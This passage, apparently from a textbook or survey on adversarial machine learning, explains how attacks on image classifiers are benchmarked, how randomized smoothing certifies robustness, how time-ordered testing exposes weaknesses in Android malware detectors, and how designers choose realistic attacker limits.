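where ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the size of change at which the ideal attack has fooled the network on every image. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10. If the area is 3 for the ideal attack and 5 for a real one, the real attack scores (9 − 5)/(9 − 3), or 67%.

One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions, in a variant that limits the total change to an image, scored 90.9% in its creators' code and 26% in a popular library. By default, the library restarted the search five times while the original ran it once, so the library's version used up its passes before it could try smaller changes. The difference would be smaller if a designer allowed more computing time or changed this setting. Still, a report that a classifier withstood a well-known attack means little without the code and settings used. No attack scored 100%, which again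 favours combining several. Cinà and colleagues covered only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so designers of malware detectors have no comparable ranking.

### What a certificate covers

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof of a lower bound, and together the two can leave little uncertainty about the true value. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network for handwritten digits labelled 93.96% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy on those images lies between these figures, and no future attack within the same limit can bring its accuracy on them below 93.32%.

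Such proofs were long out of reach for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by proving something about a vote instead of about the network itself. They add random noise to many copies of an image x, let the network f classify each copy, and return the most common answer. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

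R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius R is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

The proof works because a small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old cloud and the new one overlap heavily and most of the votes stay the same. With two classes, the network that loses the most votes is a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to the shift. For an alteration of size s, its share of votes for the leading class drops to

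Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ )

This stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for R when p_B = 1 − p_A. No other network with the same p_A can do worse, so the proof does not depend on how f works internally.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that labelled 67% of clean images correctly. At a radius of 3, the best certified figure was 12%, and the noise required lowered clean accuracy to 44%. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction needed far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds. Because the probabilities are estimates, each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

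A radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet picture. It allows an attacker to change a single pixel value by 127 out of 255, but if the attacker changes all 150,528 values in a picture of the usual size equally, each can change by only a third of a brightness level. The attack from the ImageNet tests described earlier, which may move every value by 4/255, can reach a size of 6.1, twelve times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover it.

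The certificate also does not cover anything that happens before the noise is added or during training. An image from a scaling attack, or one that triggers a backdoor, can therefore receive a valid certificate for the wrong label.

When the vote is close, the classifier declines to answer, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can deliberately cause this with an alteration slightly smaller than R. Although the classifier makes no mistake, a mail server or border gate that gets no answer has suffered an availability violation. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), later researchers extended the method to regions of other shapes, and others proved limits on what it can achieve.

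### Tests that train on the future

All these methods rely on realistic test samples, which evaluations of malware detectors often lacked. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid models how the functions in an app call one another. Researchers usually evaluated such detectors by cross-validation, which ignores the apps' dates, so a detector could be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014.

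A random split helps the detector because malware comes in families of closely related programs, and the split is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training set. A detector in use will encounter families that did not exist when it was trained. Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They compared cross-validation with a test in time order, in which detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps and two more years, replacing MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. The table gives the F-measure for malware.

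| Detector | Apps from | Cross-validation | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DREBIN | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

In the last two rows, the detectors do about equally well under cross-validation, but the older, linear one does clearly better when tested in time order. The detectors went two or four years without retraining, so the low scores overstate the problem for an operator who retrains regularly, though they are a fair measure of how quickly a detector goes out of date.

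The share of malware in the test set can distort the score just as badly. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless apps. Out of 1,000 apps with 10% malware, it flags 80 malicious and 45 harmless apps, so its precision is 64% and its F-measure is 0.71. If 90% of the apps are malware, the same detector flags 720 malicious and 5 harmless apps, and its F-measure rises to 0.89. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in cross-validation when malware made up 90% of both the training and test sets, three times its score in the realistic test.

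Kan and colleagues restate three rules from the earlier paper. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. The harmless and malicious samples must come from the same periods, because otherwise the detector may learn to recognize old apps instead of malicious ones. The share of malware in the test set must match the real-world share, which they put at about 10% for Android, based on estimates ranging from 6% to 16%.

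In a test in time order, the later malware comes from real attackers, some of whom were presumably trying to avoid detection. But they were responding to the detectors in use at the time, not to the one being tested, and nobody can separate the effects of their efforts from ordinary changes in how people write apps. A test in time order and a simulated attack catch different failures, so a designer needs both.

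These mistakes also occurred outside Android research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at leading security conferences and found widespread pitfalls in design, implementation and evaluation. All 30 had passed expert review, so reviewers evidently miss such problems too.

### Which attackers to prepare for

Much of the work on images assumes an attacker who may change every pixel by at most 8/255. This limit is easy to state and to calculate with, but few real attackers have reason to keep to it. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, mirror it or put a caption across it. Each of these changes far exceeds 8/255 and leaves the picture just as useful. The spammers of 2006 made an even bigger change when they moved their text into images. High robust accuracy at 8/255 would be little evidence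 that either filter could withstand such changes.

Simulated attackers can also be too capable. They usually know every weight of the network, which real attackers seldom do. Many real attackers do not need gradients, since a misspelling or a new file format may be enough.

The usual reply is that a worst-case test still bounds the risk. If a classifier withstands an attacker who knows everything, it also withstands anyone who knows less and works within the same limit. Secrets also leak, and attacks get cheaper. Gao and colleagues attacked a commercial service for little more than a dollar per photograph. Athalye and colleagues argue that designers should at least assume that attackers know the network's design and training method and can send it queries. They also write that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. That is right for a lock that must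 never open to the wrong person, but less convincing for spam, where a tenfold rise in the cost of each message could put some senders out of business.

However, the reply holds only within the limit, and only if the simulated attack comes close to the worst case. A limit of 8/255 on pixel changes, for example, does not cover cropping. Designers should therefore base the limit on what attackers in their field have done or could easily do, then search as thoroughly as they can for the most harmful change within it. Much of the research since 2018 has improved this search, but people who know the application still have to set the limit, as they did in 2014.

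Official documents also leave this choice to designers. Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to alter their output by exploiting their weaknesses. It names poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes among the threats, but it does not specify which attacks a designer must simulate or how strong they should be. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance that gives designers a common vocabulary for stating what they have tested.
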